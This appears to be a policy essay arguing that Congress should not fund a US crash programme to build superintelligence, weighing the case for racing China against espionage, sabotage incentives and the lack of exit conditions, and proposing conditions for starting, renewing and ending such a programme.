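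Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to make superintelligence safe, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Without such a lead, he feared, a dictatorship with superintelligence might last indefinitely. The argument is serious because a country level with its rival has much less freedom to wait. A national programme might also protect models from theft better than companies can.

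A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to slow down and let it shrink. In November 1944 the Americans had an enormous lead over Germany in developing the atomic bomb, and they did not slow down. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

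The lead might not last, either. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2026 warned that Chinese economic espionage now targets AI (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). If Chinese companies can copy each American advance, a sprint could bring dangerous AI closer in both countries without widening the gap between them. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj suggests that American efforts to stay ahead have already spurred on the Chinese, though this is a guess about motives.

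*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. If the first country to build it could dominate the world, rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it finished. Nuclear weapons make a direct attack less likely, but a state that expected to lose everything might take the risk.

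Even proof that China was rushing to develop AI would not be enough to justify the United States doing the same. Katja Grace, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares AI to a race between cities to drag wooden horses through their own gates. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so other cities' hurry is a poor reason to hurry too.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an international agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The delay would give safety researchers more time. The warning sign is that many more competitors would know how to build dangerous AI if the deal collapsed, so it needs exit conditions as much as a sprint does.

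Congress should not fund the programme that the commission described. It would build the feared thing, nobody has verified that China is sprinting to AGI, and no condition would end it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) poses a question that its supporters would have to answer: "How does the project end?" A better proposal would include at least these conditions:

- **Before it starts:** analysts with no stake in the programme find good evidence of a Chinese sprint, such as leading researchers disappearing from public work or the state moving large numbers of chips to a single project.
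- **While it runs:** money lapses before each much larger training run unless Congress renews it, after hearing from outsiders who argue against continuing.
- **When it ends:** the evidence of a sprint turns out to be wrong, China accepts limits that both sides can verify, or tests show that the builders cannot control their models.

Supporters of a crash programme could reply that AI is moving too fast for a six-month review. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that models can complete would roughly triple in that time. But American companies would keep working during the review, so it would delay only what the government could add to their efforts. Belfield estimated in 2022 that a crash programme with the Manhattan Project's share of national income would cost about $84 billion a year. That is roughly a seventh of what four American technology companies planned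 in early 2026 to spend in a year.
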